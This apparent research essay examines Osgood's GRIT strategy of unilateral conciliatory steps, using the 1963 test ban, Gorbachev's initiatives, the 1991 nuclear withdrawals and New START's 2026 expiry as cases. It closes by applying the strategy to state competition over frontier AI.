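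Private correspondence restarted the talks. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Kennedy on 16 March urging a new approach at the highest level. The State Department was suspicious, and Llewellyn Thompson, its chief adviser on Soviet affairs, advised against a summit. After a month of redrafting, the two leaders sent Khrushchev a joint letter offering to send to Moscow "very senior representatives who would be empowered to speak for us" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). Khrushchev received it on 24 April and spent most of the meeting complaining about the inspections affair. Thompson concluded that day that Khrushchev was not going to change his position. Khrushchev accepted the offer on 8 May, 33 days before Kennedy's speech.

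These letters only partly compete with GRIT as an explanation. They were conciliatory and came from the Western side after a failure, as Osgood would have advised, but they were secret and requested a specific reply. They also depended on intermediaries. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, had met Khrushchev secretly several times to help the two governments past the inspection dispute, and Kennedy's speech included some of his language. *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy in the breakthrough* (Pietrobon, 2016) examines this unofficial diplomacy. Goodby gives most of the credit to Macmillan, whom he calls "the unsung hero of the whole test ban" in an interview collected by ADST, an oral history project on American diplomacy. Goodby passed his own ideas to Kennedy through the British embassy, so he may overrate that channel, but the dates support his account.

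### China and Germany

Khrushchev may have wanted the treaty for use against China, a Soviet ally. The two countries had been drifting apart for years, and China was close to testing its first nuclear bomb. A Chinese delegation began talks in Moscow on 5 July, ten days before the American and British negotiators arrived, and attacked Soviet policy on a range of issues. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, came to believe that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China as a country that refused to cooperate. At a Polish embassy reception, the Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would help to call China to account when it tested a bomb.

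American intelligence agreed that China mattered but saw other motives too. CIA's *The New Phase of Soviet Policy* (1963), written four days after the signing, said that Khrushchev wanted calmer relations so that he could shift resources to the civilian economy, that he could use the treaty in the quarrel with China, and that he hoped it would lead to a new atmosphere. Only the last motive resembles what Osgood had in mind, and the fact that Khrushchev had this hope does not show that an American gesture produced it.

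The split with China is a problematic explanation because it would have explained a refusal equally well. In March Thompson had argued that Khrushchev would be too preoccupied with the split to think seriously about a test ban. After Khrushchev agreed to one, the same split became a reason for his agreement. The timing of the talks with Beijing does support the explanation, though. When Khrushchev spoke to Wilson on 10 June, he still wanted the underground question settled, but by 2 July he had dropped it. By then, eight months had passed since the missile crisis and ten since the Western draft. The two new influences that stand out in those 22 days are Kennedy's speech and the approaching confrontation with the Chinese. Wilson's impression that a limited ban already had better prospects suggests that Khrushchev may have begun to shift before either had its full effect.

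China also helps to explain American behavior. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and his advisers regarded a test ban as the best way to put pressure on Beijing. They even considered joint military action with the Soviets if China went ahead with a bomb. Harriman had instructions to explore the idea, but Khrushchev did not take it up and said that a nuclear China would be "more restrained". He may have been feigning indifference. That September, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes, 1963), a State Department intelligence report, concluded that the Soviet leadership was clearly against a Chinese bomb. If both governments mainly wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, they had a common interest in the treaty and could have signed it without thinking better of each other.

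West Germany was the third country that worried Moscow most. Washington was promoting a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO allies would run together. American officials thought it would keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb, while the Soviets saw it as a step toward one. Historian Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) places the question of a German bomb at the center of the Cold War in Europe, and suggests that fear of one led Khrushchev to start the Berlin crises. On his reading, 1963 brought a settlement in which West Germany stayed non-nuclear, American troops stayed to protect it, and the Soviets left West Berlin alone. The test ban was part of that settlement, since a West German signature would make a national bomb program much harder.

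Trachtenberg's account improves on Etzioni's by identifying something the Soviets badly wanted and partly got. If he is right, Khrushchev responded to a change in the substance of the dispute, not to a friendlier tone. But the treaty did not stop the Multilateral Force, and according to CNA, the superpowers took from 1964 to 1966 to reach an understanding on nuclear sharing within NATO. A Soviet government moved only by fear of Germany would have had good reason to hold out for that understanding before signing.

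Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, attribute the thaw of 1963 to the nuclear stalemate, strains inside both alliances and domestic pressure for reform, and they object to any account that looks only at the two superpowers. This is a problem for GRIT and for most of the game theory used to defend it, since both usually treat the rivalry as an exchange between two players. A move that reassured the Soviet Union could alarm West Germany and infuriate China, and how those governments reacted could in turn affect what the superpowers did next.

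### What the American halt gave up

American officials had considered halting atmospheric tests long before the speech. William Foster, the director of the arms control agency, recommended it to Kennedy in September 1962 and again in December, chiefly to reduce fallout. Kaysen thought a halt for all of 1963 might be feasible, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, endorsed the idea with conditions. Kennedy's staff put it aside only because Khrushchev's December letter had made talks on a complete ban possible.

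The commission's agreement shows how little the United States would lose by pausing so soon after a large test series. The plan approved for 1962 had listed 27 atmospheric tests over about three months, and the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests of all kinds that year. The answer had been different in January 1962, before the American series, when Kaysen wrote in *Memorandum from Kaysen to President Kennedy, January 5* that nobody in the government proposed giving up atmospheric testing for good. Kennedy's 1963 pledge was also conditional on the restraint of other states, including France, which had refused to stop testing, and China, which exploded its first bomb 16 months later.

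The halt was weak as a costly signal, but it may have reassured Khrushchev that Kennedy controlled his own government. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had misled him over inspections, and he had risked his standing with his military by offering them. Goodby told ADST that the announcement gave Khrushchev some comfort that he was dealing with somebody who could "really speak for the U.S. government". Even a small concession can show a president's control if he publicly overrules officials to make it. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff had insisted that only energetic testing "in all environments" would keep the United States ahead. Goodby had proposed the halt, so he is not a neutral judge of its effect, but his explanation is more specific than a general improvement in mood.

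Khrushchev clearly liked the speech. The day after the negotiators initialed the treaty, he told Harriman it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. A CIA report of 11 June, based on a Soviet official at an international organization, also described an immediately favorable reaction. Khrushchev may have been flattering a visiting negotiator, and the official was too optimistic about inspections and China. Still, supporters of GRIT need this kind of evidence because it bears on what Soviet officials thought, not only on what happened next.

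### Whether Kennedy was following Osgood

Matthew Bunn wrote in a 2013 article for the Belfer Center that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book, and in a 2023 article that the initiative "drew on" Osgood's ideas. But the Clinton St. Quarterly reported in 1987 that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had not heard of GRIT until quite recently and said Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech.

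Both could be right, since Kennedy could have read a book that his adviser had never heard of. But Bunn was writing half a century later, and Bundy's recollection is secondhand and dates from more than twenty years after the events. The documents on the test halt point to Foster and Goodby, who wanted to reduce fallout. Theodore Sorensen, who drafted the speech, recalled that Kennedy valued a suggestion from Cousins that a peaceful posture would at least make Soviet attacks on American policy "sound hollow and hypocritical". This reasoning is closer to the propaganda Osgood deplored than to his strategy.

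Whether Kennedy had read Osgood matters less than it may seem, because GRIT is mainly a claim about how a rival responds, and Khrushchev could see the speech and the testing halt but not what had inspired them. The case supports the theory well if the speech changed Khrushchev's mind, even if Kennedy had never heard of Osgood. It gives no support if Khrushchev signed because of China, however closely Kennedy followed Osgood's book.

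If Bundy was right that nothing was planned after the speech, then 1963 tested a conciliatory opening followed by improvisation, and it provides little evidence about the patience that sets GRIT apart from more cautious strategies. Moscow also never stayed silent long enough to test that patience.

### Testing moves underground

Skeptics also doubt that the treaty achieved much. The journalist I. F. Stone argued in The New York Review of Books (1970) that "the arms race merely moved underground". The total volume of testing rose after 1963, and by the late 1960s the United States was testing underground in the megaton range. Those tests helped perfect missiles with several warheads and defenses against them. As part of the administration's case for the treaty, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had testified to the Senate that confining the Soviets to underground tests, where Americans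 had more experience, would prolong American technological superiority.

The Joint Chiefs set four conditions for supporting the treaty: an aggressive program of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better monitoring of other countries. Maintaining the readiness program until 1993 cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion. Osgood had wanted a government to control every department so that its conciliatory message stayed consistent, but Kennedy could win support in Washington for his first large step only by promising the military more of the nuclear testing and weapons research that the step was supposed to restrain.

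Stone thought Khrushchev had received nothing concrete in return. In July Khrushchev had suggested troop reductions in Germany and an exchange of inspectors at airfields and railway junctions to guard against surprise attack. The Western negotiators agreed only to inform and consult their allies about his proposed nonaggression pact. Stone believed that this failure helped bring about Khrushchev's fall in 1964. If so, an unanswered concession can ruin the leader who makes it. Mastny (2008) asks in the title of *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty* whether the treaty was "a missed opportunity for Détente". If it was, Washington would be at least partly responsible, though deterrence theorists did not expect GRIT to fail on that side.

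The treaty did what its public supporters most wanted, however. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, although France went on until 1974 and China until 1980. The benefit was substantial, since a 2001 government study tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The superpowers also handled disagreements over testing better than they had in their 1959 quarrel over earthquakes. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive material, which could count as a technical violation, but neither side criticized the other in public, under what the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) calls a "gentlemen's agreement".

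But Kimball and Boese observe that by ending the most visible part of the arms race, the treaty also reduced public pressure for a complete ban, which governments did not conclude until 1996. The treaty satisfied many of the people whose pressure Osgood was counting on to bring about the next major agreement.

### What one case can establish

The treaty is weak evidence that Kennedy's initiatives mattered, because the missile crisis, the Soviet split with China and the existing draft treaty also made an agreement more likely. Suppose a historian begins by thinking it equally likely that the initiatives mattered and that they did not. She puts the chance of a treaty by August at 60 percent if they mattered and, because of the other causes, at 40 percent if they did not. Learning that the two sides signed should then raise her confidence in the initiatives only from 50 to 60 percent. Without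 those other causes, she might have put the chance of a treaty at 10 percent if the initiatives did not matter, and the same news would have raised her confidence to about 86 percent.

The causes may also have worked together. The crisis could have made Khrushchev want an agreement, the quarrel with China could have made delay less attractive, and the speech could have made it easier for him to accept terms he had called unacceptable. If so, no single cause produced the treaty, and the same speech might have achieved nothing in 1961, when Kennedy's earlier appeals failed.

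The 1963 case alone cannot show how often conciliatory moves succeed. It is evidence against the claim that the Soviets would exploit every such move, though the American halt in testing gave up so little that it offered them little to exploit. The nearest comparison is the Soviet halt of 1958, which came without a recent nuclear crisis and still drew an American halt within months. That exchange produced no treaty, and it ended when one side decided it needed to test again.

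## Later trials between Washington and Moscow

The exchange of 1963 never tested Osgood's advice to keep making concessions while a rival stays silent. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, came much closer. Over four years he announced a long series of conciliatory steps. The American government rejected some, accepted others and was slow to offer any of its own.

### Gorbachev's steps, 1985–1988

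Within a month of taking office, Gorbachev declared a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and on 29 July 1985 he suspended Soviet nuclear tests. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff (1993), in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, list four extensions of the test halt in 1986 and an offer to accept inspectors on Soviet soil. The Reagan administration kept testing, and in February 1987 the Soviets resumed theirs.

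The Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests was less generous than GRIT requires. In March 1986, for example, Moscow said it would refrain from testing only until the next American test. The political scientist Alexander George thought the moratorium too conditional to count as GRIT, though other scholars have counted it.

A moratorium on anti-satellite weapons in the same years was more successful. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put these weapons into space. Gorbachev continued the halt to testing in 1985 and asked Washington to join, but the administration tested an anti-satellite weapon that year. In 1986 Congress cut off money for one year for tests against objects in space, provided the Soviets also refrained. It kept some version of this restriction until 1995, according to George Bunn and David Holloway's *Arms Control without Treaties?* (1998).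 Osgood had hoped that public pressure would make a rival respond, and in this case elected representatives forced a response against the president's wishes.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles has a different history. In 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the Soviets would remove 1,100 missiles in return for an American promise not to deploy missiles that did not yet exist. According to Wittner in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, some officials later said the administration had expected Moscow to refuse. NATO began deploying the American missiles in late 1983, and the Soviets walked out of the talks. After negotiations resumed in 1985, Gorbachev came to accept the zero option. He was also willing to make deep cuts in long-range weapons and allow limited American research on missile defenses, because he thought his domestic reforms depended on an agreement,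 according to Nogee in *Gorbachev's Arms Control Strategy*. In February 1987 he proposed negotiating the intermediate-range missiles separately, and the two governments signed the treaty that December.

Stephan Kieninger writes that George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, believed this treaty required a Western buildup first, because Moscow would not otherwise reduce its own missiles. Brookings (2016) also treats NATO's commitment to deploy as a condition of success. This case fits deterrence theory better than GRIT, since Gorbachev made his concessions in a negotiation, on terms proposed by the West, after the West had armed. But pressure alone does not explain the result, because the same deployment had led earlier Soviet leaders to leave the talks.

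In his boldest step, Gorbachev told the United Nations on 7 December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years, whatever happened in the coming talks on conventional forces. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991 and disband. Soviet forces in those countries would lose 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks. Bunn and Holloway write that these withdrawals were larger than any NATO had asked for in 14 years of negotiations. The chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff said that if Moscow carried them out, the threat of a surprise conventional attack on Western Europe would in practice "go away".

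This initiative followed Osgood's rules closely. Gorbachev announced it publicly with a timetable, demanded nothing in return and kept his nuclear forces. It was also a credible signal of peaceful intent, because a government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tank divisions much more than a peaceful one. He then took further steps. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact published military data that NATO had sought for years and agreed to make much larger cuts than NATO in tanks and artillery.

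NATO began to respond in May 1989, when it offered to limit combat aircraft and attack helicopters, which it had previously refused to discuss. It also gave up a new short-range nuclear missile planned for Germany. In July 1990 it promised to treat nuclear weapons as a last resort. It would not consider cutting its naval forces, where its lead was greatest, and senior Soviet officers complained publicly that the West had not reciprocated enough. Many of the conservatives who thought Gorbachev had given away too much supported the failed coup against him in August 1991.

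### The dispute over what Gorbachev achieved

In the fall of 1988 Gorbachev and his advisers adopted the slogan "We'll rob you of the enemy", which is almost a summary of Osgood's theory. Bunn and Holloway think he was deliberately trying to change the West's image of the Soviet Union. Alan Collins, who examined the case in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998), is less sure, and allows in *Reply* (1999) that Gorbachev perhaps used a GRIT-type strategy unconsciously.

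Collins treats the Cold War as a security dilemma. He argues that Gorbachev's military concessions mattered because they removed the most tangible sign of the confrontation. This account gives Soviet choices a larger role than they have in the common claim that American strength forced Moscow to submit.

Jason Ralph replied in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) that this was "half a Cold War story". He agreed that GRIT had helped to end the military conflict, but thought the Cold War itself ended only when the two sides came to share a liberal identity. Until then, he argued, American leaders could not fully reciprocate. They also doubted whether Gorbachev would stay in power long enough to keep his promises. Collins answered that the United States had worked closely with authoritarian governments throughout the Cold War. He added that Gorbachev had not waited for his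 generals, since he announced the 1988 cuts two years before a draft of the new Soviet military doctrine appeared.

If Ralph is right, GRIT has a limit that Osgood's rules do not account for. A rival that objects to a government's political system as well as its military forces may not fully reciprocate until that system changes. The timing gives him some support, since NATO made its July 1990 promises after communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe.

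Richard Bitzinger's *Gorbachev and GRIT* raises a more basic doubt about whether arms control succeeded because of the unilateral steps or in spite of them. He pointed to the lack of a Western response. Unilateral concessions could even have delayed a treaty, because a government has less reason to bargain for something it expects to receive anyway.

Collins accepts much of this description. He thinks the Reagan administration was intent on taking Soviet concessions without reciprocating, and that it credited them to its own tough negotiating. Deterrence theorists had warned that a rival would learn from concessions that pressure works, and in this case the United States learned that lesson. Collins also thinks the experience partly explains why Russians felt betrayed in the 1990s. Extreme politicians exploited that feeling, which forced moderates to oppose NATO's expansion and delay approval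 of START II, a treaty on long-range weapons. An unanswered concession can therefore have harmful effects years later, under a different government.

Suspicion of Gorbachev lasted longer in the United States than in Europe. Collins attributes West Germany's warmer response partly to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control. Thomas Risse-Kappen traces some of Gorbachev's ideas about security to similar networks. These personal contacts may have built some of the trust that Osgood expected announcements to build.

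### A statistical comparison

Gorbachev's arrival, his initiatives and American pressure overlapped, which makes them hard to separate in a narrative. Schneider and colleagues tried to do so with data on 504 months, from January 1948 to December 1989. Coders had rated publicly reported acts by each superpower toward the other on a 15-point scale. The researchers added up the weighted friendly acts in each month and subtracted the hostile ones, which gave each country a monthly score. Their main model was roughly

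Soviet score = 0.24 × American score + 34.8 × *G* + other terms,

where *G* is 0 before March 1985 and 1 afterward. The other terms represent the influence of earlier months and a few unusual events. In this model, Gorbachev's arrival raised the Soviet score by about 35 points a month, as much as a 145-point improvement in American behavior would have done. No other change of Soviet leader had a permanent effect. The result was almost as strong when the researchers dated the change to December 1984, before he took office but when he was already chairing some leadership meetings.

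To test GRIT, Schneider and colleagues marked each month in which Moscow announced an important initiative. They counted 21 announcements in 19 of the 58 months from March 1985 to the end of 1989. They found no significant additional effect in these months and concluded that unilateral steps had not gone beyond the ordinary pattern of tit for tat.

The test is weaker evidence against GRIT than it appears. It measures Soviet behavior toward the United States, whereas Osgood's main claim was about how the rival would respond. The model also tests for an effect in the month of the announcement, although Osgood expected trust to build gradually. Because every initiative came after Gorbachev took power, a lasting effect of the whole series would look like an effect of his leadership. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not capture tacit bargaining well.

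Schneider and colleagues found only ambiguous evidence that American pressure worked. American behavior did not become significantly more hostile when Reagan took office, because the downturn had begun under President Carter. Soviet behavior did track American behavior more closely during Reagan's presidency. A one-point change in the American score went with a change of 0.46 points in the Soviet score that month and 0.21 the next, compared with 0.11 in the same month under Carter. The researchers suggest that American firmness made Moscow pay closer attention. But the figures are positive, so harsher American behavior went with harsher Soviet behavior. The figures should be negative if pressure had quickly produced concessions. Monthly data cannot show whether the cost of the arms race wore the Soviet Union down over decades.

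Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman judged GRIT more favorably in *Three-Way Street* (1990), a study of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They found that reciprocity was important between the superpowers and called Gorbachev's policy a "super-version" of GRIT. The most effective strategy in their simulations was a form of GRIT in which the level of cooperation kept rising, while a steady series of gestures improved relations only while it continued. This supports the game theorists' point that the steps have to grow, and counts against Osgood's advice to keep them the same size while a rival does not respond.

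Bunn and Holloway draw on the same research to explain why tit for tat does worse than GRIT. A single friendly act with no request for a response is usually too weak to overcome the inertia of the rival's bureaucracy. They also cite George Downs and David Rocke, who found that leaders are reluctant to go first when they are unsure of the response and need results soon. Few governments may therefore be willing to start GRIT, even though it works better once under way.

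### The withdrawals of 1991

After the August 1991 coup failed, the Soviet Union began to break up. Thousands of its short-range nuclear weapons were scattered among republics that might soon become independent, and Moscow controlled them less tightly than its long-range missiles. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home most of its short-range weapons, and he invited the Soviets to do the same. Gorbachev replied eight days later with cuts that went further.

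| | United States, 27 September | Soviet Union, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-range weapons** | More than 3,000 to dismantle and more than 1,000 to store | More than 10,000 to withdraw, many of them for dismantling |
| **Forces taken off alert** | Long-range bombers, and missiles already due for elimination | Long-range bombers and about 500 land-based missiles |
| **Main exception** | A few hundred bombs stayed in Western Europe | Weapons moved to central bases inside the country |
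| **Verification** | None | None |

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Quote of the Day* (2011), the historian Raymond Garthoff described these weeks as a time when the arms race ran in reverse. Osgood had used the same image in 1962.

Speed was the main reason to do without a treaty. Negotiators of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe had spent most of their time on definitions and baseline figures. A similar negotiation in 1991 could easily have outlasted the Soviet Union, which dissolved that December. Bush could order the withdrawals as commander in chief, without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. His first step was also easy to reverse, since it only moved the weapons to American territory. Most important, both governments wanted Soviet warheads under firm control, so Bush's request also served Gorbachev's interest.

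That common interest makes 1991 weaker evidence for GRIT than the size of the cuts suggests. Moscow had already begun withdrawing weapons from the other republics before Bush spoke. Bunn and Holloway also doubt that the two governments acted without consulting each other first. *Finishing START and Achieving Unilateral Reductions* (Baglione, 1997) argues that neither Soviet weakness nor domestic politics fully explains the cuts, and gives the leaders the principal role. Gorbachev could have moved his weapons quietly and left the rest of his forces alone, so Bush's announcement probably broadened the Soviet measures even if it did not start them.

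The missing definitions and baseline figures caused trouble later. In 1998 the two countries were reportedly dismantling 1,500 to 2,000 warheads a year. At that rate, 10,000 warheads would take five to seven years, but the governments had still not agreed on how to count or verify the weapons they destroyed. Bunn and Holloway warned that this lack of agreement could make similar initiatives harder to defend politically. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, criticized New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, because it did not cover tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons, the kind Bush and Gorbachev had dealt with informally. He called Russia's advantage in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

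### The end of New START

In *Just GRIT and Bear It*, Bidgood (2021) proposed reviving the strategy between Washington and Moscow, citing Kennedy's and Bush's initiatives as precedents. She argued that restraint would suit the cuts in military budgets she expected after the pandemic. Because GRIT does not require matching steps, she thought it could also make agreements possible between countries with unequal arsenals and among more than two countries. A year later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Washington broke off its talks with Moscow on strategic stability.

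Moscow made the next offer on 22 September 2025, when President Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. The treaty held each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed launchers, and the two governments had already used its only permitted extension. The White House press secretary said the proposal sounded "pretty good", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, and President Donald Trump called it a good idea. Washington gave no formal answer, and in January 2026 Trump told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires."

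New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without an agreed cap for the first time in more than half a century (The Washington Times, 2026). Trump wrote that day that American experts should work on a "new, improved and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one. American opponents argued that the limits prevented the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter both Russia and China, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026).

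Putin's offer was closer to Schelling's reciprocal measures than to GRIT. Russia would keep limits it said it already observed, and only if the United States did the same. Washington would also have had to rely on its own intelligence to check Russian compliance, because Russia had suspended its part in the treaty's inspections in 2023. How much Moscow was giving up depends on which side could expand faster. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster. If she was right, Russian restraint had some value as a signal. In *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (Gottemoeller, 2026), she welcomed the search for a better treaty but still argued for keeping the limits for another year.

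Six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, and that he expected Washington to do so for the foreseeable future. Tacit restraint could therefore continue after an offer was refused. But Moscow did not add new concessions, though Osgood would have advised it to. In July Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov accused Washington of choosing an arms race (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026). In August a source told the Moscow newspaper Kommersant that Russia saw no point in further initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September the Kremlin was saying that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

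On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits and, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), no timetable. That morning Trump had said that he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that China asked whether he would cut the American arsenal by 2,000. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that he called this "a hard thing" for him to do. Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would join arms control.

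### Which steps drew an answer

| Step | Condition attached | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev's troop cuts, 1950s | None | None |
| Soviet anti-satellite restraint, 1983 | American restraint | Congress stopped American tests in 1986 |
| Soviet nuclear test halt, 1985 | American halt | None |
| Soviet troop cuts, December 1988 | None | Partial, from May 1989 |
| American short-range withdrawals, September 1991 | None | Larger Soviet withdrawals after eight days |
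| Soviet nuclear test halt, October 1991 | None stated | Congress restricted American tests in October 1992 |
| Russian offer on New START limits, 2025 | American observance | Refused in February 2026 |

Bunn and Holloway reviewed superpower initiatives since 1953 and concluded that conditional offers had usually worked best. A leader can defend such an offer more easily at home, and private talks beforehand reduce the risk of a rebuff. But Bunn and Holloway thought that Gorbachev's unconditional troop cuts had produced the most important long-term results. Their list of major initiatives omits the 1985 test halt, a conditional offer that failed, and the New START offer has since failed too. Attaching a condition makes a step safer for the government that takes it, but the other side may still not reciprocate.

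The size of the concession doesn't explain the pattern either. Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men, about four times as many as Gorbachev, but the Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda. It thought that economic conditions had forced Moscow to make them and that they mattered little in an age of nuclear weapons. Khrushchev was meanwhile boasting about his missiles and telling the West that communism would bury it. He abandoned his latest round of cuts in 1961, when Kennedy expanded American forces during the Berlin crisis. Gorbachev withdrew the forces best placed to attack Western Europe, and his speeches were also conciliatory. This comparison supports Osgood's warning against mixing threats with conciliation better than the events of 1963 did.

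The two test halts suggest that what the recipient wants matters more than a concession's size or whether it is conditional. Moscow stopped testing in 1985 and again in 1991, but the United States responded only to the second halt. By then the Cold War was over, and the Joint Chiefs would not pay for the further safety tests that the weapons laboratories wanted. Downs and Rocke likewise concluded that a large gesture has a better chance if the rival is unlikely to have "deadlock" preferences, meaning that it would rather both sides arm than both hold back. A government with such preferences will refuse to match a concession however much it trusts the other side. An American official who wanted more warheads because of China would have had a reason to refuse Putin's offer even if he fully believed it.

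Tension had already fallen far below its 1983 peak when Gorbachev announced his troop cuts and when Bush brought home short-range weapons. Osgood designed GRIT for a rivalry as hostile as that of 1962. When relations were at their worst in the early 1980s, and again after the invasion of Ukraine, American presidents declined Moscow's offers. The only matching restraint came from Congress, three years after Andropov's promise.

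## The case for unilateral restraint in AI competition

No published work appears to apply Osgood's strategy by name to competition in frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. GRIT does appear in AI research on other subjects. *ALSO* (2026) includes it among the instructions a software agent can receive before a negotiation, and *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) invokes it for AI-assisted talks between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists "What unilateral mechanisms could reduce racing?" as an open research question, and its suggested answers include promising to share the benefits of AI and releasing information to build trust.

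Several writers propose measures that resemble Osgood's, though they do not compare the two. His rules help identify which of these measures could start an exchange of concessions.

### Whether racing pays

People who argue for racing usually treat AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma. They assume that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at every kind of thinking, will gain a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals permanently. On this view, each government should hurry, whatever the other does.

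*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the payoffs from racing are overstated. Haste makes it more likely that people will lose control of AI or that a frightened rival will start a war, and the winner shares these dangers. The winner also may not dominate its rivals, because they can steal its models or sabotage its data centers. The paper's first table values racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, mutual racing at 2 and restraint alone at 0. To account for these arguments, the paper then lowers racing alone to 3 and mutual racing to 1.

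The numbers are illustrative. Even with the lower payoffs, a government with any doubt about its rival should race if its own choice has no effect on what the rival does, because racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if it does not. The case for restraint therefore depends on whether holding back makes the rival substantially less likely to race. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing will hold back if Washington races. Racing is then worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.6, to Washington. Restraint is worth more only if it raises the chance that Beijing holds back above about 53 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a government should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

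They also argued in 2025 that governments were not yet racing, so a government that treated a race as inevitable might start one. That premise soon became outdated. By September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) described fierce competition both between the two countries and among the companies inside each.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how dangerous AI would have to be for a pause to pay. Two states each choose to race toward superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all economic tasks, or to pause and make it safe. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that hurts both states, while a winner that paused has none. The cost of a catastrophe, *C*, is measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1. If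 the rival is pausing, a state should pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1.

If the rival is racing, it should pause only when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1.

*W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. *B* measures how much racing helps against a rival that pauses, and *L* is the chance that the rival wins when both make the same choice. If the rivals are evenly matched in a winner-take-all race and *B* is 1.5, the thresholds for *C* are about 1.6 and 8.9. A government that puts *C* at 3 is between them, so it should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. This is again a Stag Hunt, in which a concession that raises trust can change the outcome.

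Pausing first is easier for the state in the lead. If it has a 73 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, its thresholds fall to about 0.4 and 4.3, while its rival's rise to 2.8 and 13.4. If both states put *C* at 5, the leader does better to pause even if its rival races, and the rival's best reply is then to pause too. If both put it at 1, the rival would use the leader's pause to catch up.

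The game lasts one round, so it cannot show how a series of small steps would work. But *C* depends partly on belief, and a government can influence what its rival believes about the danger. The policy researcher Helen Toner, whom the Center for American Progress quotes, thinks that "a huge way to influence China is just to honestly show what we're observing". Evidence about AI accidents could change a rival's view of the technology, and so make restraint attractive even if the rival remains suspicious of the other side.

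### Promising not to use an advantage

A government can also show restraint in how it would use AI, without slowing its development. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, but they worry that a rival that expects one might start a war to prevent it.

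Costly signals are harder to send in AI competition than in Kydd's model. Patell and Guest show that a sacrifice made in advance fails as a signal if the prize is domination. An aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a war while it builds its AI, so it will make the same sacrifice. A penalty for breaking a promise works better, but only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. If an aggressive government values domination at 100 and its reputation at 10, its promise is not credible. Its leaders may also change, or want more once they have more power.

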